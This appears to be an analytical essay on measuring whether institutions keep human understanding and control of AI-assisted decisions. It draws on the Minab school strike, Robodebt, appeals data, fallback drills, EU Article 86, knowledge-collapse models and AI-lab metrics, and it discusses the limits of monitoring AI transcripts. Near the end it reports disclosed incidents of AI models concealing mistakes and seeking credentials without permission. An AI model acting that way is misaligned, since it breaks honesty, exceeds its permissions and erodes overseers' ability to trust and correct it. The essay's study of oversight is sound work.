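Two American missiles hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who described a series of smaller failures. The military's database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite images had shown walls separating the school from the base since about 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

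The White House wanted an overwhelming first strike, which left little time to finalise targets. Planners used Maven, Palantir's targeting platform with AI features, to cut hours of work on target lists to minutes. The Pentagon had also reduced the regional command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site.

People dispute how much AI is to blame. The officials said that some staff relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag stale intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected that. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. United Nations investigators concluded that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". President Trump, who had earlier suggested that Iran was to blame, said in July that he didn't think anybody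 would ever be able to say what happened.

If the officials are right, staff misunderstood what one of their main tools did, and this loss of understanding contributed to the strike. It had little to do with the wait for an explanation afterwards, because some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. By 12 March, ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) had relayed a New York Times account of a preliminary inquiry that blamed outdated targeting data.

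Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth promised that the formal investigation would take "as long as necessary", according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). Lawmakers were demanding the findings by July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In September, the officials told the Los Angeles Times that the report had been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* then reported plans to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. The findings were still unpublished about nine months after the war began, according to *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?* (2026), a summary of a Newsweek analysis by the Iranian agency ABNA.

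The Pentagon says its investigation is still open, and armies have legitimate reasons to keep some targeting methods secret. But holding a nearly finished report until after an election suggests unwillingness to explain more than difficulty in doing so. The main uncertainty is that this evidence comes from anonymous officials.

Another failure in the same war supports this reading. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. The Pentagon released few details over the next nine months, and the Associated Press obtained the army's report on 2 December. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) describes a report of nearly 400 pages, more than 50 of them completely blanked out, with little analysis of what the army should do differently. Press accounts of the report mention no role for AI. If the Pentagon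 is this slow to explain a failure that didn't involve AI, its delay over Minab is weak evidence that AI has made the military harder to understand.

Time-to-explanation is most useful when someone compares failures that involved AI with similar ones that didn't. A legislature could also give the records to independent investigators with security clearance and measure how long they take to explain the failure. If they need three weeks and the institution took nine months, the complexity of the failure didn't cause the delay.

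### Appeals

Whether people can correct an institution needs to be measured separately from whether they can explain it, because either can be true without the other. The formal measures of influence can describe in theory how people steer an institution, but courts and agencies already hold more practical evidence, such as the share of appeals that change the outcome.

The share of appeals that succeed is difficult to interpret. According to KFF, a health research organisation, American insurers running Medicare Advantage plans refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment, fully or partly, in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of these refusals, and 81.7 percent of the appeals succeeded at least in part. Appeals therefore overturned about 10 percent of all refusals, at least partly. The high success rate shows that the insurers could reverse decisions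 when challenged, but also that they had refused many requests they were later willing to approve.

A low success rate for appeals can be a worse sign than a high one. For years the highest Dutch administrative court agreed with the tax office that parents had to repay their whole childcare benefit, and it changed its reading of the law only in October 2019. Anyone who tracked appeals before then would have seen most parents lose and might have concluded that the tax office was usually right.

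An institution can also lose an appeal and keep making the same error. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the Australian tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that income averaging couldn't prove a Robodebt debt. The department didn't challenge the ruling, so the decision settled only one person's case, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. The scheme continued for more than two and a half years after that. An auditor should therefore also measure what share of the affected cases an institution reopens after it loses an appeal.

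### From an order to changed behaviour

A more direct measure of steering is how long an institution takes to change its behaviour after a lawful order from a court, minister or regulator. The measured time should end when an outsider can see that new decisions have changed, and there should be a separate date for when the institution has corrected its old ones. In Australia, the government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, the month of the court case, but did not announce refunds for 470,000 debts until six months later.

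An institution that is hard to understand can still have good safeguards, and regulators can sometimes add them before anyone can fully explain a failure. The SEC approved emergency trading pauses for individual shares 35 days after the flash crash, well before its staff published their account of it. The rule worked without a full explanation because it only had to stop trading when a price moved too far.

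The British government moved faster in August 2020, after an algorithm lowered about 39 percent of the A-level grades that teachers in England had proposed. Pupils received their results on 13 August, and the government dropped the algorithm on 17 August after protests. Ministers could do this in four days largely because schools had already submitted the teachers' grades, which could replace the algorithm's.

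People with the authority to intervene in a system may fail to correct it if they don't understand it. In late July 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers and left old code running on the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August, that server began sending unwanted orders. According to the SEC's findings, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse. Within about 45 minutes the firm had sent more than four million orders and taken on positions that cost it over $460 million.

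An organisation can measure how quickly it responds to orders before a crisis happens. For example, a regulator could order a harmless change, such as new wording in every refusal letter, and time how long all the letters take to change. It should record the slowest office's time as well as the average, because if 19 offices make the change in a day and the twentieth takes three months, the order takes three months to have its full effect.

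### Working without the AI

The strictest test of correction is whether an organisation can switch its AI off. Sienicki and Sienicki call human disempowerment permanent only if people have no realistic way to restore their influence, and an organisation that can't function without a system has lost one such way. Its managers have little control over the system, even if they have formal authority to stop it.

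In a fallback drill, an organisation works without its AI for a set period and measures how much it gets done and how well. Suppose the benefits agency normally decides 1,000 claims a day, but its staff decide only 400 a day during a three-day drill. This leaves a backlog of 1,800 claims. If the agency can then decide 100 more than usual each day, it needs 18 working days to catch up. Staff could still deal with 300 urgent claims a day during the drill, provided they can tell which claims are urgent without the system. Experts should re-decide a sample of the claims, because staff may keep up their speed by making more mistakes.

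Organisations have rarely published results from switching off AI for this purpose. The Polish colonoscopy trial came close because doctors worked without AI on some days, but it measured individual doctors, not whole hospitals. Older forms of automation provide better examples.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control skills were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures. A drill that tested only hand-flying would have missed these problems. An agency should likewise check whether its staff can still notice problems and plan their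 work, not just whether they can fill in the forms.

Hospitals have written procedures for working on paper when their computers fail. *Implications of electronic health record downtime* (Larsen, Fong and colleagues, 2018) found 76 reports of safety problems during such failures. In 35 of them, staff had no procedure or didn't follow it, and they carried it out successfully in only 21. Staff file these reports when something goes wrong, so the figures exaggerate how often procedures fail. But they do show that a written plan is weak evidence that people can carry it out.

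In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, which became an unplanned test of whether people could run the grid by hand. Engineers drove to substations, closed the switches and restored power within hours. They could do so because the equipment still had manual controls and enough people knew how to use them.

A drill in one office can overstate how well it would cope with a real AI failure. If the office borrows staff from its neighbours, or sends difficult cases to a contractor who still uses the same AI model, its results depend on help that would disappear in a general outage. Regulators could run a joint drill for organisations that use the same supplier. That would be expensive and would harm some people who needed a quick decision, so hospitals and emergency services may have to use a simulation with old cases instead.

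### Whether AI makes institutions easier to examine

AI could make institutions easier to understand as well as harder. An agency can log every input to an AI system, the version that handled it and the result, whereas an official's reasons may exist only in her memory. Language models can also search and summarise archives too large for an inquiry's staff to read. After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies.

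Logs of this kind show what the system did. A perfect record of Robodebt's calculations would have revealed the averaging at once, but not why officials had disregarded their lawyers. The royal commission needed emails, memos and witnesses under oath to find that out. If officials start making such decisions in conversation with an AI assistant, an inquiry will need those conversations too.

More disclosure can also make an institution harder to follow. An agency can answer a request for transparency by publishing 10,000 pages of model documentation that leave the claimant knowing no more than before. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance on AI only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation takes less effort than doing the task unaided. Spatola warns that explanations may otherwise be little more than a "compliance ritual".

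An auditor can test an agency's disclosure by giving it to the people it is meant for. Twenty claimants could each spend half an hour with the published material and then say who or what made a given decision, on what grounds, and who could change it. If five answer correctly, 25 percent of the group could use the disclosure. A second group could try the same task with an AI assistant, which might help a great deal. The auditor would need to check the assistant's answers against the records, because a clear summary that gives the wrong grounds would be worse than no summary.

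AI may also affect what information there is to find. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) expect that AI agents could one day act as archivists, reorganising stores of knowledge and so affecting which parts people can still access and understand. They recommend technical systems that record where information came from. As a simple precaution, an institution could start now to keep an unedited copy of its records that no AI system can alter.

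Sahoo (2026) is more pessimistic about registers, audits and appeals in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. All of them depend on people with the expertise and standing to use them, and Sahoo argues that institutions will lose those people as they chase one visible crisis after another. In his simulation, human capacity passes a point of no return within 15 to 20 years without such safeguards, and within 25 to 35 years with them. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions and aren't a forecast. The dependence on people is real, however, and an auditor could easily track it by counting how many outsiders used a register last year and how many lawyers or advisers can challenge an automated decision.

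### The right to an explanation in the EU

Article 86 of the AI Act gives some people the right to ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The right applies only if the organisation based the decision on the output of a high-risk system in one of the areas listed in the Act, such as employment, education, credit or public benefits. Critical infrastructure is on that list, but Article 86 excludes it. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

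Other EU and national laws can restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. AlgoSoc points out that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already entitles people to an explanation of some automated decisions, so Article 86 mainly matters for decisions the GDPR doesn't cover, including many in which a person made the final choice. The EU's Court of Justice clarified the GDPR right in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian woman who couldn't get a mobile phone contract for 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles behind the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

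It is not entirely clear when people can start using Article 86. The Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force a few days earlier, kept that date. But it postponed the requirements for the listed high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same date for systems "classified under" the Act's high-risk rules. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed requirements, so it appears to apply already. An organisation could still argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules take effect, and courts may have to decide.

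Even when it fully applies, Article 86 would probably help in only one of the four cases. It would cover the Dutch risk model. Robodebt's arithmetic may have been too simple to count as AI under the Act, military systems are excluded, and share trading isn't on the high-risk list. Article 86 also doesn't require the organisation to say who can change the decision, which is one of the three questions.

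## Combining the readings and deciding when to worry

An agency that seeded errors, tested its staff and timed its response to court orders would soon have a set of figures, some improving while others got worse. The meaning of each figure depends largely on the others.

### Patterns across the indicators

Three figures are especially useful together: how much of the work AI does, how well the responsible people score on unaided checks, and how often their attempts to correct the system succeed.

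| Work that AI does | Scores on unaided checks | Attempts to correct the system | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Steady | Succeed | Harmless specialisation |
| Steady | Falling | Succeed so far | Decay of understanding |
| Steady or rising | Steady | Fail | Loss of steering |

Suppose a benefits agency's system handles 40 percent of claims one year and 80 percent three years later, while the staff's scores on the test of understanding don't change. The staff have probably given up routine work that they can still explain. But the agency should check that the test covers the work the system has taken over since the first year, because questions written then may leave all of it out.

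If the system's share stays at 80 percent and scores fall, the experienced staff may be retiring, or the supplier may have changed the model. A harder test would also lower scores, so repeating some questions every year helps show whether the decline is real. Training and better records might reverse a real decline, and the agency has a reason to act before corrections start to fail.

Training would do little for staff who can explain exactly why the system flags seasonal workers and have asked the supplier three times to stop it. They need a different contract or more authority. The agency should also check how long similar changes took before it used AI, because its IT department may always have been slow.

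Chan and colleagues also recommend reading their metrics for AI companies together. A company that uses more AI in high-stakes decisions may simply have better AI, but there is much more reason for concern if defects in its AI-generated work are also increasing.

### A dashboard or a single index

Ministers and boards often want one number. Suppose an agency reviews 60 percent of its decisions one year and 80 percent the next, while its reviewers' catch rate, which it measures with seeded errors, falls from 70 to 30 percent:

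| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions reviewed | 60% | 80% |
| Catch rate | 70% | 30% |
| Index with three quarters of the weight on the reviewed share | 62.5 | 67.5 |
| Index with equal weights | 65 | 55 |
| Share of errors that review stops | 42% | 24% |

The first index rises even though review stops far fewer errors. An index of this kind will rise whenever the reviewed share has more than two thirds of the weight.

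Multiplying the two figures works better because it gives the share of errors that review stops (0.6 × 0.7 = 42 percent in the first year). No such formula connects a test score with the time it takes to obey a court order. Anyone who averages those two has to decide how many points on the test make up for a month's delay.

A dashboard avoids this by showing each figure separately, but a manager can nearly always point to a figure that went up. An agency can limit that problem by announcing in advance which figures matter most and how large a change would require a response. If it also wants a summary, it could report how many figures are below their minimum. That fits Lin and colleagues' view that strength in one ability doesn't make up for weakness in another.

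### The case for a sharp threshold

An alarm level makes most sense if there is a point beyond which recovery becomes very hard. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model mathematically how such a point could arise. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how diseases work, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms, and good decisions need both.

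People who work hard on their own case also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants to fix her own software, but others benefit if she writes up the solution. AI that gives good advice on her particular problem leaves her with less reason to make the effort, so she contributes less to the common stock. The stock also loses value as the world changes. In the model it follows this rule:

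next period's stock = 1 ÷ [Σ² + 1 ÷ (X + λIe)]

Here X is the current stock of general knowledge, e is each person's effort, I is the size of the community that shares what it learns, λ is how much effort adds to the stock, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. People choose e by weighing the benefit to themselves against the burden of the effort. The benefit falls when AI advice improves. It also falls when X falls, because details about a case are less useful to someone who lacks the general knowledge to interpret them.

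This second effect can produce a downward spiral. When the stock is small, halving it reduces the effort needed to maintain it to about a quarter. If people respond by halving their effort, that is still more than enough, and the stock recovers. If they cut their effort to a sixteenth, the stock keeps shrinking. The outcome depends on how steeply the cost of effort rises. If the cost is proportional to e^α, the stock can collapse for good only if α is below 1.25. Near the point of collapse, an α that low means that a 10 percent fall in the reward for learning would cut effort by more than a third.

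A society whose people respond that strongly can have a critical stock of general knowledge. Learning sustains itself above that level, but below it general knowledge drains away even if AI gets no better. More accurate AI raises the critical stock, and sufficiently accurate AI makes collapse certain from any starting point. Pooling knowledge more widely lowers the critical stock. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes the policy that follows from the model: a moratorium on AI agents until the stock recovers, then a permanent cap on the accuracy of their advice.

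### Doubts about the threshold

The model is theoretical, and Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate how much people cut their effort. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, call this the pivotal unknown. They expect it to differ between fields, since professional norms and mandatory training keep some people learning regardless of what AI can do. They also consider a cap on AI accuracy politically infeasible and would rather strengthen the pooling of expert-checked human knowledge.

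The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites and to regions with restricted access. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis. In that case, less of that reasoning is public, but programmers may understand as much as before. They may also have spent the time they saved on harder problems and shared what they learned.

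In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model consists of identical cohorts that never overlap, and argues that adding older people who live alongside the young would change the results about stability. That seems right, because experienced people can pass on what they know after newcomers have stopped learning it for themselves. But having experienced people around would also make the loss of understanding harder to notice until they retired.

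The basic version of the model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is already untrue in mathematics, where AI has helped prove new theorems. Acemoglu and colleagues find that some knowledge survives a collapse if AI can generate it. When we measure comprehension, though, an AI-made result counts only if some people understand it.

The model is still a useful guide to what to measure. Researchers could track how much people publish for others, how sharply they cut their effort as AI improves, and how quickly their knowledge goes out of date. But researchers can't yet use the model to decide which readings should raise an alarm.

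### Where a forecast of irreversibility comes from

Sahoo's simulation does put dates on a threshold, so it is worth checking where its numbers come from. Human capacity to contest AI decisions changes each year by this rule:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − pD − q)

D is the share of decisions that institutions delegate to AI, p is the yearly loss from delegation, and q is the loss in years when the capacity goes unused. The "time to irreversibility" is how long capacity takes to fall below a critical level:

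| Scenario | p | q | Time to irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.03 | 0.02 | 40–50 years |
| Baseline | 0.08 | 0.09 | 15–20 years |
| Fast | 0.15 | 0.15 | 8–12 years |

Sahoo takes the loss rates from research on outsourcing, privatised prisons, military contracting, fading skills and reliance on AI, but the rates often match the research poorly. For example, Sahoo cites a paper called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* for a loss of 10 to 20 percent a month in complex cognitive skills. That loss would compound to between 72 and 93 percent a year, yet Sahoo derives a yearly rate of 8 to 12 percent from this and similar figures.

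A check against American budget data has a similar problem. Sahoo reports that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from 86 to 52 percent of all federal spending. The federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion was less than 6 percent of the total, not 86 percent.

Sahoo's published rule has no term for recruiting or training people, so capacity can stay level or fall but never rise. With steady delegation, capacity must eventually drop below any threshold, whatever the loss rates. All three scenarios therefore reach the threshold because of how the rule is written, though Sahoo considers their agreement reassuring. An institution that wanted to use such a model would have to measure both its own losses and how fast it can rebuild capacity.

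### Setting an alarm in practice

Without a known tipping point, an agency can still set a minimum for each figure and watch the trend above it. Chance affects both methods. Suppose reviewers normally catch 70 percent of errors, and the agency seeds 100 errors each quarter and investigates if reviewers catch 60 or fewer. It would have a false alarm in about 2 percent of quarters. If the true catch rate suddenly dropped to 55 percent, the agency would have about an 87 percent chance of detecting the drop that same quarter.

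A slow decline is harder to detect. If the rate fell by 2 points a quarter, the agency would need about eight quarterly readings to have a good chance of telling the trend from noise, and by then the rate would be down to 56 percent. With 400 seeded errors a quarter, five readings would be enough. Watching for trends therefore gives an earlier warning only if the agency collects enough data.

The more figures an agency watches, the more likely it is to get a false alarm. If it watches ten independent figures, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one that year is about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A single alarm should therefore lead to a closer look. Switching a system off could require two related alarms, or one from a figure that measures harm directly.

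A precise threshold can still be hard to apply. Anthropic's safety policy, as Chan and colleagues describe it, sets a threshold of two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in a single year. In November 2026 METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought the company appeared to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. If this is the same threshold, METR's best estimate is almost exactly at it, though measured against a different baseline, and the range extends well to both sides. A policy should specify in advance whether to use the best estimate or the cautious end of the range to judge if the threshold has been crossed.

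### Early and late signs

An alarm is useful only if it leaves time to respond. If training a fraud examiner takes four years, an agency needs to notice a coming shortage at least four years before its last examiner leaves. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics give late warnings because they record automation that has already happened. They add that automating the last task that depends on people might greatly speed up AI progress while barely changing the metrics.

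Defects that customers find, failed fallback drills and unexplained accidents are late signs. They are fairly reliable because something has already gone wrong. Early signs concern the conditions for understanding, such as whether people have time to read what AI produces and whether anyone is learning the job.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. It is therefore clear, even before any error appears, that most of them can't be reading it all.

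The company is also hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports a fall from 27 to 9 percent. This could leave fewer people who know the work well enough to supervise it in ten years, although experienced staff may be better supervisors today. More encouragingly, setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 percent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026, and agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person. People evidently still control the pace, but the waiting also gives the company a reason to remove them from the process.

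Sahoo suggests tracking how long policy experts stay in jobs devoted to prevention, and how often people challenge AI recommendations. Length of service is easy to measure and hard to fake. Fewer challenges could mean either that people have given up or that the recommendations have improved. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on a forum about effective altruism, treats individuals' dependence on AI for their thinking as an even earlier sign. It leaves open when such individual dependence means that an institution's staff are still formally accountable but have less real control.

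### Random samples and samples chosen for risk

Auditors should look for problems where they are likely, but they need a random sample to estimate how common problems are. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions, of which 1,000 look risky. It gets 20 percent of the risky ones wrong and 2 percent of the others, so 380 decisions, or 3.8 percent, are wrong. An auditor who checked only risky cases would report an error rate of 20 percent. If a better screening tool later picked out cases with a 30 percent error rate, the reported rate would rise to 30 percent even though the agency was making no more mistakes than before.

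The auditor can combine the two approaches by sampling both groups and weighting each result by the group's share of the total (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 percent). Chan and colleagues use random subsets in one of their metrics to track defects in AI-generated work. For each sampled code change or analysis, a company would record how it was reviewed, any faults, how serious they were, and whether anyone found them before release.

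Anthropic's monitoring system passes roughly 50 cases a week to people, and Mint describes these as the highest-priority ones. Because the cases are selected for risk, they can reveal serious incidents but not how often the system misses one. To estimate that, people would have to read some transcripts chosen at random.

Even random reading can miss rare problems. If people read 50 random transcripts a week for a year and found nothing wrong, they could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below about 1 in 870. According to Business Today, the system flags one or two transcripts per 1,000, so the 100,000 it flags each week imply a weekly total of at least 50 million. At that volume, a rate just below 1 in 870 would still mean more than 50,000 bad transcripts a week. Checking for rare failures therefore requires targeted searches and seeded errors, because random reading can only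 rule out common ones.

### Existing attempts to track several indicators

*Tracking AI Influence* is a public dashboard about gradual disempowerment that collects related news and indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society. The indicators track what AI is taking over, so a rise in them could reflect harmless specialisation or something worse.

The Anthropic Economic Index, despite its name, is also a dashboard. It shows how people in every US state and hundreds of occupations use Claude, and whether they collaborate with it or delegate to it. In January, Anthropic (2026) added five measures: the skills of the user and the AI, the complexity of the task, how much autonomy Claude has, whether it succeeds, and whether the purpose is work, education or personal. Claude rates these by answering questions about anonymised transcripts.

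Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) also classifies what a session produces, such as a document or an app, and rates Claude's autonomy from 1 to 5. Autonomy averaged 0.37 points higher in the programming tool Claude Code than in ordinary conversations and Cowork, another Anthropic product. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the work on the same kind of task. A blog post or article typically took 13 rounds of discussion in a conversation but a single instruction in Claude Code.

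The same report links usage to a survey of about 9,700 users. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their careers and felt that their skills were gaining value. They may be right, but people often overrate their own understanding, and nobody tested them. The sample also overrepresents computer and mathematical occupations, which account for about 30 percent of respondents but 4 percent of American jobs.

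Changes in where people use AI can distort such figures. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that coding was moving from the Claude.ai website to more automated workflows in the company's API. Someone who tracked only the website would have seen less coding and might have concluded that people were delegating less.

In September, Anthropic published three measures of its own research. More than 90 percent of that research involved AI at least as a collaborator. In one week of July, about 6 percent of the computing power for AI research and development went to safety work. These measures and the Economic Index help measure delegation, but neither source includes an unaided check or a catch rate. They could supply the first column of a table like the one above, but someone else would have to fill in the others.

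### Who should collect what

Chan and colleagues divide the work of tracking AI research among three groups:

| Who | Task | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Track how automation affects oversight | AI's part in high-stakes decisions, researchers' use of time, permission lists |
| Companies | Compare the automation of safety research with that of other research | Tests of AI on research tasks, staff surveys |
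| Companies | Track how much of the work AI does | Number of researchers, use of computing power and its share of spending |
| Governments | Set up confidential reporting, perhaps with published industry totals | High-stakes decisions, AI attempts to subvert research, use of computing power and its share of spending |
| Third parties, such as research nonprofits | Make estimates from public sources | Use of computing power, number of researchers |
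| Third parties | Build tools and design surveys | Time-tracking software, questions about productivity and decisions |

The record of defects in AI-generated work would be the best evidence of whether oversight succeeds, but Chan and colleagues expect it to take companies the most effort. Companies would collect most of the figures themselves and might understate automation for fear of government intervention, so Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders corroborate the results or collect some of the data under a standard procedure.

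In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months, including cases where its models concealed mistakes or sought credentials without permission. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* notes that the disclosure was voluntary and that the industry has no common standard for it. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company to monitor measures like its own. For its November assessment, METR's agreement allowed it to say whether its findings depended on evidence that Anthropic had redacted, so readers at least knew where they were relying on METR's word.

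The division covers only companies that develop AI. In a benefits agency, the staff could keep the logs, a national audit office could draw the random samples and plant the errors, and the legislature could set the alarm levels before anyone sees the year's figures.

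## Why no measure has been accepted

No legislature has set alarm levels like these, and no measure of lost comprehension is generally accepted. Several explanations are plausible, but some are much stronger than others. Some explain why nobody can put a number on the loss for a whole society, but few explain why a benefits agency hasn't tested its own staff.

### Disagreement over definitions

Researchers who define power mathematically haven't agreed on a formula. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares the candidates against four requirements. A measure shouldn't depend on assumptions about which goals people are likely to have. It should count someone's influence over outcomes, not luck, give zero and one clear meanings, and show how much power someone has lost.

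A well-known measure called POWER averages how well someone could do across many possible goals. It fails the first two requirements, because a person who is rewarded whatever they do scores highly without controlling anything. Empowerment, measured in bits, fails the last requirement because it leaves out what the person wants. A more cautious approach ranks one situation above another only if it is better in every respect, but this leaves many pairs unranked. For example, a claimant who now gets her money faster but has lost her right to a hearing would count as neither better nor worse off.

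The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* points out that measures based only on which outcomes remain possible would miss when a bystander loses influence to someone else's AI assistant.

People also disagree about values. Sienicki and Sienicki describe human agency with a number from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence), but only as shorthand. The number doesn't show how influence is divided among people or which decisions they can still contest, and choosing which kinds of influence matter is a value judgement. A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raised the same problem using Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which people live in comfort among machine Minds far more powerful than they are. The commenter asked whether these people are empowered or pets, which a test of comprehension couldn't answer.

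Disagreement over definitions explains well why there is no single index for society, but it doesn't explain well the lack of testing in particular jobs. An agency can ask the head of its fraud unit why the system flagged a claim without first settling on a definition of understanding.

### No past record and no known outcome

Most organisations can't recreate the missing record from before AI, and a baseline gets harder to find every year. For example, *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index of human influence over culture that compares the variety of AI-made works with the variety of human ones, but fewer works will be clearly human as more artists use AI. This is also a reason to start now, since an agency that tests its staff this year can compare next year's results with this year's.

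A more serious obstacle is that no society has permanently lost control of its institutions to AI, so nobody can check which indicators would have given warning. Doctors, by contrast, treat high blood pressure as a warning sign because researchers followed thousands of people and counted who had strokes, and lenders can check credit scores against later defaults. A warning that prevented the loss of control would also be hard to verify. If falling test scores led a government to retrain its staff and nothing then went wrong, critics could call the warning a false alarm.

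Researchers could check indicators against smaller failures instead. Suppose 200 offices take a test of understanding, and each year about seven of the 100 lowest scorers and three of the 100 highest scorers have a serious failure. Chance often produces a difference that small in a single year. Over five years the totals would be about 35 and 15, which would be fairly strong evidence that the test predicts failures.

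A test that predicts office failures might not predict the loss people fear most, in which services keep running well while human influence fades. This best explains why there is no society-wide measure.

### Who holds the data

AI companies have reasons to keep results private whichever way they turn out. Chan and colleagues propose comparing how well AI systems do research tasks alone and in teams with people. If the teams do much better, the result could undermine a company's marketing of its agents. If AI does better alone, the result could raise public fears about unemployment or uncontrolled AI progress. Companies readily publish benchmark scores, which help them recruit staff, but may leave out the weak ones.

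Selective publication can mislead badly. If ten companies had catch rates of 10, 20, 30 percent and so on up to 100, their average would be 55 percent. If only the best three published their rates, the published average would be 90 percent.

Outsiders may also see less of the systems themselves. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models in-house once they can do AI research, and a fifth expected companies to release them.

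Existing certificates don't measure human understanding. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold one under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that its auditors check whether management processes exist, not what the staff understand. None of the figures that the two companies publish about their own research measures staff understanding either.

Secrecy therefore explains a lot about why there is no accepted measure for AI laboratories, but much less about why there is none for public agencies, because agencies hold their own records and legislatures can order them to publish.

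### Systems that keep changing

A time series is useful only if its readings are comparable, and the rapid change in AI makes that difficult. Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so those tests could no longer measure improvement. Experiments that compare people with AI are also hard to repeat because each new group of participants has different skills.

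In the user-rated conversations that Sharma and colleagues tracked over time, signs that people had adopted false beliefs rose sharply from June 2025. The rise is hard to interpret because the models may have changed as well as the users. Anthropic had released its Claude 4 models in late May.

Bank supervisors have had similar trouble. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other American agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their statistical models. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance leaves out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules, so it wouldn't cover a calculation like Robodebt's income averaging.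 Supervisors won't criticize banks for ignoring the guidance.

The OCC addressed part of this gap less than seven months later, in November, when it published a supervisory framework in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the US government's new term for AI. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* explains that the framework covers generative and agentic AI but sets no new requirements. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that examiners may consider whether a bank's staff have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. The OCC also accepts that checking a system once may not be enough if its behaviour keeps changing.

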